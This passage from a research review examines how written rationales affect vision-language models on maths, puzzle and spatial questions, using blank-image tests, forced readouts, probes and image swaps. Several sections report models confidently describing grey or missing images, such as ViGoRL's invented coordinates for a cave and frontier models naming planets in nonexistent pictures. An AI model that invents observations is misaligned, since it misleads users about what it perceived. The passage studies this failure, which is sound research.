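| See nine facts, then make a hard inference | 0.85⁹ × 0.5 = 11.6% | 0.80⁹ × 0.9 = 12.1% | +0.5 |

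On a mixed task with one fact, a rationale helps if it improves the inference by a larger factor than it worsens the seeing. Here the seeing gets worse by a factor of 0.85/0.80 = 1.06, so raising t from 0.5 to 0.54 would be enough. If the model can make the inference without writing, the rationale adds little to offset the loss in seeing. This could become true of more tasks as models get better at inferring without a rationale.

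With nine facts, the small losses in perception together cancel nearly all of the gain, and with ten the rationale would do harm. This may partly explain why algorithmic puzzles gained so little on average, although the calculation assumes that misreadings are independent and that each one ruins the answer, which won't always be true.

On logic and algorithmic puzzles, where the average gains were small, larger models tended to gain from a rationale, while smaller ones often gained little or did worse. Perhaps writing a rationale hardly raises t in a small model. That would fit Wei and colleagues' finding that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

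### Errors between seeing and inferring

Jin and colleagues argue that vision is the main limit on these models. Their evidence includes the 20-point gap already mentioned between sub-questions that need the image and ones that don't. For one geometry problem, the visual sub-question asks how two triangles in the figure are related (they are similar). The textual one asks for the solution to (12 − 8)/y = y/8, which is y = 4√2. The researchers checked 400 of these sub-questions by hand and found that 93.0% of the mathematical ones and 88.5% of the logical ones were correct.

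However, the two kinds of sub-question may not be equally hard. The textual one in this example gives the model an equation that is already set up, which could explain part of the 20 points.

Jin and colleagues also found that a model's score on the original maths problems correlated more strongly with its score on the visual sub-questions (0.836) than with its score on the textual ones (0.703). That is consistent with their argument, but the study compares at most 22 models, and both correlations are high.

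In their error analysis, more than 80% of the errors on logic puzzles were in what they call visual reasoning, where the model saw the picture's contents correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. More accurate perception alone wouldn't fix these errors. In one puzzle, a hexagon contains the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and a question mark. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly answered 3, which makes three pairs that each add up to 10. When it wrote a rationale, it read all five numbers correctly, tried several patterns, settled on 6, and then answered 8 after unspecified "additional checks".

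### Looking at the picture again

A long rationale gives a model the chance to check what it saw. To test whether models do this, Jin and colleagues cut each rationale into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label two kinds of checking. "Visual reflection" covers remarks such as "Let me double-check the image", and "verbal reflection" covers doubts about the reasoning itself. In reasoning models, verbal reflection rose until about the middle of the rationale and then fell, while visual reflection declined steadily from the start. They call this pattern "Look Light, Think Heavy". They also found that attention shifted from the image to the text, though this doesn't establish that the shift causes errors.

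The decline in visual reflection is less worrying than it sounds. GPT-4.1 was told to count plain descriptions as well, such as a remark that there seems to be a red circle next to a box. Even a careful solver would describe a geometry figure first and calculate afterwards, so some decline is to be expected. To tell whether the models check too little, one would need to know how often another look would have corrected a mistake.

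In another, more convincing test, the researchers covered key details of the images with mosaics, so that the questions no longer had a justifiable answer. The reasoning models then wrote more doubts of both kinds, including doubts about what they could see, but they seldom declined to answer. Evidently a rationale can express the right doubt and still have little effect on what the model does.

### Models trained to reason

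Jin and colleagues compared six of the reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers started from. The average scores of the five open models over the 12 tasks changed little, from a gain of 1.6 points for MM-Eureka-Qwen-7B to a loss of 2.3 for QVQ-72B-Preview. Jin and colleagues suspect that developers trained these five too narrowly on mathematics.

The sixth, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, gained 6.3 points on average, with gains of 24.7 on algorithmic puzzles and 18.0 on mathematics. It also gained 8.5 points on counting and 10.5 on knowledge questions about images, two of the three tasks where asking ordinary models for a rationale had lowered accuracy. It lost 8.3 points on spatial questions, although the paper describes its gains on reasoning tasks as consistent.

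The comparison shows that a model that writes long rationales can count at least as well as the model it came from. Because the two versions also differ in training, it can't show that writing more improved the counting. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the losses on perception tasks could be smaller in the models that leading developers have released since.

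## Spatial questions, and rationales about a blank image

In Jin and colleagues' tests, rationales barely helped with spatial questions, which ask where things are, raising scores by 0.6 points on average. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested only spatial questions and found that rationales mostly lowered scores. It also replaced the pictures with plain grey images to test whether the models would detect that the images were blank.

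### Thirteen spatial benchmarks

Seven of the 13 benchmarks mostly use single images and two-dimensional relations. One question asks where a cave is relative to some trees, and another asks which of two items is larger. The other six involve depth, motion or several views. MindCube questions, for example, show one scene from different viewpoints and ask how the objects are arranged. All the questions are multiple choice. Kancheti and colleagues count seventeen models in the preprint and sixteen in the abstract of the published version. The figures here come from the preprint.

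The direct-answer prompt described the model only as a spatial-reasoning assistant solving a user's question. The rationale prompt added an instruction to write out its thinking before the answer. Because the direct-answer prompt didn't rule out reasoning, some of the "direct" answers may have started with a little of it.

| Model | Direct answer | With a rationale | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
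| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52% | 55.95% | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68% | 59.68% | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11% | 64.50% | −2.61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81% | 42.23% | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39% | 61.91% | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33% | 37.18% | −1.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35% | 62.26% | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05% | 65.55% | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40% | 67.79% | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65% | 69.00% | −0.65 |
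| GPT-5-mini | 69.78% | 69.86% | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86% | 60.63% | −1.23 |

All seven open models did worse with a rationale, by 2.5 points on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost accuracy on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Its largest drop, from 83.78% to 76.09%, was on a test of depth and 3D relations.

Some of the other rows deserve less weight. InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B scored close to the 38.83% that guessing would give, so their scores had little room to fall. More than half of InternVL3.5-38B's drop comes from two benchmarks. On one of them, MMSI-Bench, its score fell from 30.6% to 12.7%, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about 25% there without seeing the pictures. The grading model marked any output without a clear choice as wrong, so many of these rationales probably never reached an answer. On the other 11 benchmarks, InternVL3.5-38B lost 2.2 points.

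The scores of OpenAI's models rose or fell by about a point or less, which doesn't fit the abstract's claim that rationales "consistently" degrade spatial reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that these models were protected by their short rationales. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, wrote about 3,600. But Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost only 0.64 points, which makes that explanation doubtful. The GPT-5 models may also have done hidden reasoning under both prompts, which would make the two conditions more alike.

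### Models trained to reason

Eight of the models in the study are reasoning models that other developers built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they wrote rationales, seven of the eight scored below the 62.68% that the original model reached by answering directly, two of them by less than 0.2 points. R1-Onevision scored lowest, at 46.88%, but it reached only 47.84% without a rationale, so its low score seems to come from its training.

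Leaving out the rationale raised the scores of six of the eight models by 0.1 to 1.8 points. GThinker fell from 62.52% to 39.38% because of a formatting failure. On many questions it produced a stray tag and then blank lines until it ran out of tokens, so the drop isn't evidence about whether writing a rationale improves its visual perception.

Prompt wording is a more general problem. Each reasoning model received the prompt its developers had trained it on. With the ordinary request for a rationale instead, GThinker scored 59.57%, about three points lower, which is as large a difference as the effect being measured. The safest comparison is within Qwen2.5-VL, where three sizes of the same model lost 2.6 to 3.0 points under the same pair of prompts. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

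### A grey image and a way to decline

For the blank-image test, the researchers replaced every picture with a uniformly grey one of the same size. The first version kept the original questions and options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored at about chance, with or without a rationale, while seven of the eight reasoning models scored between 41% and 44%. Those seven models could evidently get a few answers right from the wording and general knowledge.

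The scoring for this version counts any refusal, such as "cannot determine," as a wrong answer, so a model could score low either by honestly declining to answer or by guessing badly. R1-Onevision's 28.10% is well below chance, which suggests that many of its outputs didn't choose an option.

The second version adds an option, "Cannot determine from the image", and counts it as the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time when answering directly, but only 43.4% of the time with a rationale.

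| Model, writing a rationale | Accuracy with the real images | Chose "cannot determine" for grey images |
|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99% | 47.73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.68% | 43.40% |
| ThinkLite | 62.61% | 36.00% |
| ViGoRL | 60.68% | 30.95% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.26% | 25.28% |
| TreeVGR | 61.11% | 11.35% |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88% | 11.22% |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86% | 7.29% |
| GThinker | 62.52% | 5.55% |

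The guessing rate on the original options suggests that a model choosing at random would pick the added option a little over a quarter of the time. Four of the reasoning models picked it far less often. They favored the options that described a scene, which a failure to notice the blank image would not fully explain.

The 33-point fall in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the best evidence in the study, because only the request for a rationale changed. The low figures for the reasoning models are harder to interpret, since these models differ from Qwen in both training and prompt. Instructing a model to check its reasoning also does not guarantee that it will. GThinker was instructed to mark each visual cue and, before concluding, to check that the cues supported its reasoning, yet it declined least often of all. VL-Rethinker, whose prompt also asked for regular self-questioning, declined most often.

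On one benchmark, OmniSpatial, the prompt told every model to pick the most plausible option and never to reply that information was insufficient, so choosing the added "cannot determine" option came close to disobeying. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got this prompt in both conditions, so the instruction can't easily explain the difference between them. More seriously, the researchers don't report how often the model picks "cannot determine" when the real picture is present. Some of the 76.41% could reflect a general tendency to choose that option.

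### The cave and the trees

ViGoRL, a reasoning model trained for spatial questions, received the question about the cave and the trees with one of the grey images, which showed neither. It wrote that the cave entrance appeared to be at the bottom of the image and the trees higher up. It gave the coordinates (300, 450), later added (250, 550), described the cave's position as clear, and answered "below".

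ViGoRL's prompt required coordinates in its reasoning steps, and its training had taught it to tie each step to a point in the image, so the model didn't come up with them spontaneously. The prompt also told it to choose the most relevant option when the answer was unclear. The format is meant to keep the reasoning anchored to the picture, but here it only made an invented scene look as if it had been measured.

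The sentence probably came from the expectation that caves are usually below trees. If ViGoRL had been given the real photograph, and it had shown a cave below some trees, the model might have written exactly the same words. They would then have been grounded, but a reader still couldn't have told whether the model had used the image, because a sentence such as "the cave appears at the bottom of the image" reads like an observation whatever produced it.

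With videos too, precise detail is poor evidence that a model saw what it describes. In an example from *TRAPSBench* (2026), an object's motion was completely hidden from view, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object entering from the right at 1.0 seconds, hitting a wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back.

### Images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models no image at all, not even a grey rectangle. They wrote 200 questions that presuppose a picture, in 20 categories, and sent only the text. They call it a "mirage" when a model answers as though it had seen the picture, without expressing doubt or mentioning that no image was attached.

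All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify "the celestial object shown in this image", GPT-4.1 answered Saturn and cited its rings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon, and Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars and described a polar ice cap. Gemini 3 Pro also reported 98 people in a crowd that didn't exist.

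Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, which was meant to keep them accurate, made them describe absent images more often. Most models did so 90% to 100% of the time under this instruction, apparently because it implies that there is an image. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Without that statement, models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through developer interfaces, but adding it largely removed the difference.

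A model can invent an image and still answer correctly. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and about 48% without them. Asadi and colleagues stress that the score without images is larger than the gain from adding them. This overstates the case somewhat, because they describe the questions as having four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 was still about 23 points above chance, which is about 45% of its margin with them. That is a lot for a test of vision, and far more than the few points above chance that the reasoning models managed on grey images in the spatial benchmarks.

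GPT-5.1 did better when it was left to assume that there was an image than when the researchers told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. With the second prompt, it did worse in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects and better in five. The researchers suspect that behaving as though an image exists lets the model use patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess, though they say this is an inference. Their explanation is possible, but the second prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

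How often a model invents an image depends on its training and on what the prompt allows. OpenAI runs a similar test by asking questions about charts that have been removed. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 only 9%. The rate rose again in later models. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking answered about 34% of the time. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of the time when the prompts had strict output rules, such as giving only an integer, and 54% when the rules were looser. OpenAI's explanation is that the model followed the format instead of declining to answer. This accounts for only part of the rise, since 54% is still well above GPT-5.1 Thinking's rate.

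The spatial study was right to add an option that let models decline within the required format. Because of that option, following the format is a weak explanation for why some models answered anyway. But the rates from Asadi and colleagues and from OpenAI don't isolate the effect of writing a rationale. The relevant comparison for that is still the one within Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though this is a small model from early 2025.

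Training probably explains much of the behaviour. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the usual training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches a model how to respond to one. After extra training to decline, the model no longer invented answers about blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question. The model also began to decline some questions it should have answered.

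Other researchers look for the problem outside the written text. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence between 57.3% and 75.0% of the time. Their detector ignores the rationale and uses a separate model to measure how well the question matches the image. Withholding the answers it flagged cut the rate to 7.5%. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that answering without an image can be detected from a model's internal activity. That is encouraging, since Asadi and colleagues noticed no difference between models' written descriptions of real and absent images.

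### Right answers, wrong observations

Uppaal and colleagues found that correct answers can follow false visual details even when the image is present. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025), an earlier paper by two of Kancheti's co-authors, counted such cases using 150 pictures from IQ-style tests of shapes and patterns. Each picture came with a reasoning question, and the researchers added a simpler one about its contents, such as how many triangles it had. Models sometimes got the reasoning question right and the simpler one wrong.

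Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the reasoning questions, with 41% correct. Kanade and Ganu read its responses by hand and found that 29% of the correct ones contained errors about what was in the picture, while only 54.8% had no errors of any kind. The sample is small, since these percentages correspond to about 62 correct answers. With accuracy at 41%, some of those answers were surely lucky, and other errors may have concerned parts of the picture that didn't affect the answer. In either case, someone who checked only the final answers would have had no reason to doubt the descriptions.

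The full *Do You See Me* benchmark asks 2,612 questions about generated images, such as how many shapes of a certain kind appear or which option completes a broken outline. People averaged 96.49%, and the best of the eight models tested averaged about 50%. The researchers also had models rewrite each picture as drawing code before answering, a sort of rationale made only of observations. This generally didn't help and often lowered accuracy, and the code got shapes and orientations wrong. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

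A model can also misdescribe a detail it detected, as in *SPD-Faith Bench*. *ReactBench* (2026) uses images edited to give an object an unexpected attribute. In one example, the model noticed the odd attribute early in its rationale, but then reasoned that the object had the usual one.

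## How a false written sentence overrides a correct view of the image

A model that can answer a question correctly from an image can get it wrong if it writes about the image first. Kancheti and colleagues had found that rationales mostly lower scores on spatial questions. Zhang looked for the sentence at which the answer goes wrong in 15 open vision-language models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and tested whether the same error occurs in six closed models from late 2026. Nearly all his questions have two options and concern depth or position, for example whether one shape is in front of another.

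### Reading the answer after every sentence

His main tool is the *forced readout*, in which he appends "Answer: (" and compares the probabilities of the option letters. He does this right after the question to get the direct answer, and again after every sentence of the rationale, as in Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test. The *commit sentence* is the one after which the correct option's probability drops below 0.5 and stays there.

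To see whether an answer depends on the image, Zhang uses pairs of images with opposite correct answers. In most pairs, two overlapping shapes trade places, so that the one behind is now in front. The *image effect* is

E = P(original's correct answer | original image) − P(original's correct answer | paired image)

If a model gives that answer for 90% of the originals and still gives it for 20% of the paired images, the effect is 70 points. The effect is 100 points for a model that always follows the image and 0 for one that ignores it.

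For one pair of images, the question is whether a hexagon is in front of another shape. When Qwen3-VL-8B answers directly, it gives different answers for the two images. When it writes a rationale, it describes the hexagon as "on top" in both images and answers yes both times, so it gets one wrong.

The readouts locate the damage. In the earlier example from this model, the false statement that took the correct option from 0.85 to 0.00 was the commit sentence. But the commit sentence isn't always the first false one. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, checked 120 rationales in which Qwen3-VL-8B had turned a correct direct answer into a wrong one. In 70 of them, the model had already written something false about the shapes earlier on:

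| Point in the rationale | Correct option's probability | Effect of swapping the image |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first false sentence | 0.92 | 54.8 points |
| Just after the first false sentence | 0.92 | 52.5 points |
| Just after the commit sentence | Down 91 points in one sentence | −0.5 points |

The early false sentences had almost no effect on the answer. They mostly misdescribed the overlap, and only 11% contained an explicit depth word such as "in front" or "behind", compared with 71% of the commit sentences. This difference in wording can't fully explain the weak effect, because a rule-based search found 37 early false sentences that did state which shape was in front or behind, and these left the correct option at 0.98.

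### Length, format and access to the image

Writing a rationale also lengthens the input and puts text between the image and the answer, and either could lower accuracy by itself. Zhang tested this on 2,850 questions with eight open models. Six did reliably worse with a rationale than when they answered directly, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and one did better by 2.5. He then replaced each rationale with neutral text of the same length about the history of paper, and accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of that for direct answers.

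That result depends on where the model's turn ends. The filler was harmless when it ended the turn and the model answered in response to a new request. When the filler and the answer shared a turn, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points because the filler shifted the model's preference between the letters A and B. This side effect doesn't explain the losses from real rationales, since ending the turn after them recovered at most 0.4 points.

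Showing the image again after the rationale recovered at most 0.8 points, as did repeating the question. Doing both recovered at most 1.5. (Molmo-7B-D, one of the eight models, was not tested this way on the main pool because it accepts only one image.) So the harm comes from what the rationale contains, at least at these lengths, which averaged about 50 to 220 tokens in the ordinary models. Much longer rationales may behave differently.

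### Writing changes which cues count

To find out which cues the models use, Zhang made 1,600 questions about overlapping shapes in which only the overlap predicts which shape is in front, and size and height in the picture do not. He then estimated, in points, how much each cue changes a model's answer. An overlap effect of 100 would mean that the model always follows the overlap. A positive height effect means that it tends to choose the lower shape as the front one, and a negative effect means that it tends to choose the higher one.

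The table gives these effects for the direct answer, the last relation the model writes before its conclusion, and the final answer.

| Model | Height effect | Overlap effect | Accuracy, direct → with a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.6 → 44.2 → 44.2 | 6.3 → 11.9 → 13.8 | 53.4% → 56.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.2 → −4.6 → 16.1 | 28.0 → 53.8 → 41.2 | 63.7% → 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.0 → −19.4 → −16.2 | 56.5 → 59.2 → 55.2 | 78.9% → 77.3% |
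| Molmo-7B-D | 14.6 → 0.5 → 9.1 | 75.5 → 86.6 → 51.7 | 88.2% → 75.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0 → −12.4 → −12.2 | 92.7 → 81.2 → 81.1 | 96.3% → 90.3% |

Writing the relation down weakened the "lower is closer" habit in all 13 open models that took this test. The habit is useless on these questions, so models that relied on it tended to gain accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B judged the overlap almost perfectly when it answered directly, but less accurately when it wrote the relation down. Molmo-7B-D's written relations were more accurate than its direct answers, but its final answers were less accurate than those relations.

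The phrase "on top" may have contributed to the reversal in Qwen3-VL-8B, because it can mean "higher up" as well as "covering". When the model used the phrase in its first claim about the shapes, it named the shape higher in the picture 89% of the time. A model that switched from one meaning to the other would make this kind of mistake, but Zhang didn't test that explanation directly.

Losses were much larger on a different set of 431 drawings, where five of seven models lost 8 to 26 points and Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 84.0% to 58.2%. In these drawings, however, the front shape is almost always the larger one, so a model could score well by choosing the bigger shape. Its rationale may have disrupted that shortcut rather than a correct view of the overlap. Zhang acknowledges that he can't tell which happened on this set. Excluding the set reduces the average loss on the main pool from 3.9 points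 to 2.1.

The two AI judges found that, on the same drawings, 88.0% of the commit sentences they could assess contradicted the image, compared with 9.4% of comparable sentences from rationales that ended correctly. Zhang labelled a small sample himself, without knowing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with them on 23 of 24 sentences.

About 70% of the false relations put the shape that the question asked about in front, as though the question's wording had prompted the observation. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes a related fault in overlapping model families. In 64% to 93% of left-right and up-down errors, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question named.

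### What the model still encodes

Zhang trained probes on three models' internal activity at the word that states the relation. The probes recovered the true depth order with 88% to 93% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The claims being compared had the same wording, so the probes were detecting whether the written claim was false. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar result for images that conflict with common expectations. The models in that study encoded the visual detail clearly even when they answered according to the expectation.

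These figures overstate how much comes from the image. With a grey image and the same text, new probes still reached 69% to 78%, because the earlier part of a rationale contains clues about whether the next claim will be false. The real image therefore added 13 to 24 points.

A probe's success also doesn't mean that the model uses the information. The highest probe score, 93%, came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose direct answers to the same questions were barely better than guessing. When Zhang pushed Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activity toward the true relation, overall accuracy didn't improve. Correct, consistent answers before writing any reasoning are better evidence that a model had a correct view.

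### Holding the text fixed and changing the picture

To test whether the image still matters after a model has written down a relation, Zhang took each model's own rationale and removed the concluding sentence that gave the answer. Each model was then asked for the answer twice with the same text, once with the original image and once with its pair.

| Images | Models | Image effect, direct answer | Image effect, own rationale fixed |
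|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 |
| Drawn shapes | Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.8 | 0.1 |
| Photographs, mirrored left to right | Mean of seven | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Photographs with two objects pasted in, in either order | Mean of seven | 20.5 | 3.0 |

The mirrored photographs are the most persuasive case, because they are natural scenes and mirroring reverses every left-right answer. The seven models wrote 125 false relations about these photographs, and the image never led a model to give an answer that contradicted the false relation it had written.

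The exact figures depend on how much of the conclusion Zhang removed. Some rationales state the answer in more than one sentence, and removing more of those sentences raised the effect for Qwen3-VL-32B on drawn shapes from 0.1 to 14.1 or 24.2, depending on the rule for what to cut. Both figures are still far below 92.8.

Zhang accepts that a sensible reasoner ought to follow its own reasoning, so he measures whether the image still has any influence and doesn't count agreement with the text as a fault. Two other experiments address the objection that nobody swaps the picture halfway through in real use, because they leave it unchanged. In the first, he blocked access to the image from all the text after it. This changed 27% to 54% of direct answers on the drawn shapes, but only 2% to 9% of answers given after a rationale. Blocking only the end of the rationale, from the last written relation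 onward, changed 10% to 24%.

In the second, he edited the first claim about the shapes and let the model continue from there. After a true claim, five of six models were 14 to 35 points more accurate than when they answered directly. Phi-3.5-Vision went from 65.1% to 100%. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96.4% when it answered directly, 99.2% after a true claim, and 17.6% after a false one. Deleting the claim didn't help, because the models made new mistakes about as often as before. Correcting the claim but keeping the rest of the rationale didn't help much either, so an early claim seems to affect the answer mainly by shaping the sentences that follow.

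The sixth model, Molmo-7B-D, did 12 points worse after a true claim, which is a sign of a separate problem.

### True sentences with the wrong conclusion

If a model correctly writes "F is in front of K," the answer to "Is K behind F?" must be yes. After writing a true relation, models got 29.5% of such reversed questions wrong, compared with 2.4% of questions that repeated the relation as written.

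Molmo-7B-D was an extreme case. Given a true sentence of the form "F is in front of K", it answered correctly 99.0% of the time when the question repeated the sentence and 96.3% of the time when asked whether F was behind K. When asked whether K was behind F, it was right 17.1% of the time. Accurate perception doesn't prevent this mistake, because the error is in language or logic.

Zhang used this distinction to classify all 3,014 cases in which seven open models answered correctly without a rationale and wrongly with one, on three sets of drawn shapes. These are some of the models:

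| Model | Losses | False relation | True relation, wrong answer | No relation stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 473 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 449 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 539 | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 541 | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| All seven | 3,014 | 57% | 24% | 20% |

The percentages in the last row add up to 101 because of rounding. The classification covers only the text left after Zhang removed the conclusion from each rationale, and some rationales classified as stating no relation had stated one only in the conclusion.

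Rationales also corrected 2,502 wrong answers, and in three-quarters of those cases the rationale ended in a true relation. Of the 19,817 answers the seven models gave under each condition, about 15% went from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right. These changes mostly cancel out, which leaves an average change of only two or three points.

Zhang's description of the losses as seeing right and writing wrong fits some of the 3,014 better than others. Only Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo-7B-D passed his test for reading the overlap, and together they account for about a third of the losses. The other five models scored 52% to 64% on the questions where only the overlap helps, so many of the correct answers they lost must have been lucky guesses. The description fits Qwen3-VL-32B better, which Zhang analysed separately. It answered 96.3% of those questions correctly without a rationale, and in all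 145 losses where its rationale included a relation, the relation was false.

### A rule of thumb

If the answer follows the written relation, a rationale should help when the relation is correct more often than the direct answer, and hurt when it is correct less often. The photographs with pasted objects fit this well:

| Model | Direct answer correct | Written relation correct | Change in accuracy with a rationale |
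|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.7% | 55.6% | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3% | 65.1% | −2.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.6% | 68.7% | −4.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 60.8% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.8% | 81.0% | +1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 68.9% | 72.2% | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.5% | 83.6% | +5.5 |

The first two columns cover only the questions for which the model wrote a relation, and the last column covers all questions. The relations Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote were 5.2 points less accurate than its direct answers, and its accuracy on all questions fell by 2.9 points. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote relations that were 1.2 points more accurate than its direct answers, and its accuracy on all questions rose by 1.4 points, although the interval for that gain, from −1.1 to +3.9, includes zero. Molmo-7B-D, the eighth model, also changed in the predicted direction.

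The rule needs a correction for models that don't follow their own text. Let D be the accuracy of the direct answers and W the accuracy of the written relations. Let t be the share of true relations that the answer follows, and f the share of false ones. Then

change in accuracy = (W − D) + (1 − f)(1 − W) − (1 − t)W

The second term counts wrong relations after which the model still answers correctly, and the third counts right relations after which it answers incorrectly. On the 1,600 questions about overlap, Molmo-7B-D had W = 0.930, D = 0.881, t = 0.792 and f = 0.714. Judging by the written relations alone, one would expect a gain of 4.9 points, which is the first term. The second term adds 2.0 points and the third subtracts 19.3, for a total of −12.4. The measured change over all the questions, including those without a written relation, was −13.1 points.

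As Zhang himself says, this is mostly to be expected, since answers that follow the text should be about as accurate as the text. The correlation between the two sides of the rule is 0.93 across models and sets of drawings, but shuffling the written accuracies among the models still gives 0.72, because both sides subtract the same direct accuracy. The rule is useful because it separates bad descriptions from bad conclusions. It also carried over to photographs. On two benchmarks of depth questions, W − D alone predicted the change with an average error of 1.3 points, compared with 6.5 for predicting no change. But calculating W and D requires the correct answers, so a user can't apply the rule in advance to decide whether to ask for a rationale on a new question.

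This helps explain why results on ordinary benchmarks look so mixed. On 767 questions about photographs that Zhang had held back, rationales changed accuracy by −3.1 to +1.3 points, with no clear effect for any single model. Within that set, average accuracy fell by 7.2 points on one group of depth questions and rose by 8.6 points on questions about which object is higher. The average change was −0.6 points on VSI-Bench and +0.1 on MindCube, both of which use several images per question.

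Model size doesn't determine whether a rationale helps either. On the questions about overlap, InternVL3.5-38B gained 11.6 points with a rationale, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 5.6. Two small reasoning models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points when they used their usual thinking text. Their final answers still almost always followed what they had written, and they gained because their written relations were more accurate than their direct answers.

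### The frontier models

Five of the six closed models got at least 99% of the ordinary pairs of shapes right, with or without a rationale, so Zhang made a harder set of 576 questions with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and distracting shapes. The open models scored close to chance on this set.

| Model | Direct answer | With a rationale | False relation where the direct answer was right | Image effect, own rationale fixed |
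|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7% | 96.9% | 0.5% | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3% | 93.2% | 0.6% | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 4.1% | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4% | 78.8% | 7.9% | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 69.2% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0% | 59.4% | 19.1% | 2.7 |

Rationales didn't reliably hurt any of the six closed models. The largest drop, 1.6 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is within the noise. This comparison is less reliable than the one for the open models, because the closed models often reasoned in hidden tokens before giving a "direct" answer. Four of the six accept a lower reasoning setting, and rationales didn't significantly hurt them compared with that setting either.

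The models also mostly reported blank images correctly. When Zhang gave them a uniformly grey picture and asked for a rationale, five of the six said in at least 99% of their replies that the shapes were absent. The sixth, Gemini 4 Argon, described faint shapes in 9% of its replies on the hard questions and 17% on the easier ones. In those replies it named the true front shape 19 times out of 40, about as often as guessing would.

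For the last column of the table, Zhang gave each model its own earlier rationale, without the conclusion, then showed it either the original image or the swapped one and asked for the option letter. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image even though it contradicted their text. The other three followed their text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's result on the hard set means little, because the image effect there was only 14 points even when it answered directly. On the easier set, its image effect fell from 76 points when it answered directly to 12.8 when the text was held fixed. Qwen3.8-Max's fell from 99.3 to 4.7 on that set.

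Zhang had turned reasoning off for exactly the three models that followed their text, so the results don't show that three companies have solved the problem and three haven't. Claude Opus 5.5 produced hidden reasoning every time it saw a swapped image, and Gemini 4 Argon doesn't report whether it did. A second round of hidden reasoning may be what allows a model to check the image, and the three models that followed their text might do as well if they had one. GPT-6 Astra provides mixed evidence. It skipped hidden reasoning on only five hard pairs, and the image had no effect on those. On the easier set, it skipped hidden reasoning on 59 pairs and followed the image on all of them.

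On the 17 hard questions for which Claude Opus 5.5 had written a false relation, the image effect was −52.9, meaning that the model tended to give the wrong answer for both images. A model's answers can therefore depend on the image and still be wrong. Zhang concludes that the model noticed the change of image but could not correct its original mistake. It seems just as plausible that the model looked at both images properly and misread them in the same way. In the hard set, the larger shape is always behind, so a model that took the larger shape for the nearer one would be wrong both times.

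### Teaching a small model to look again

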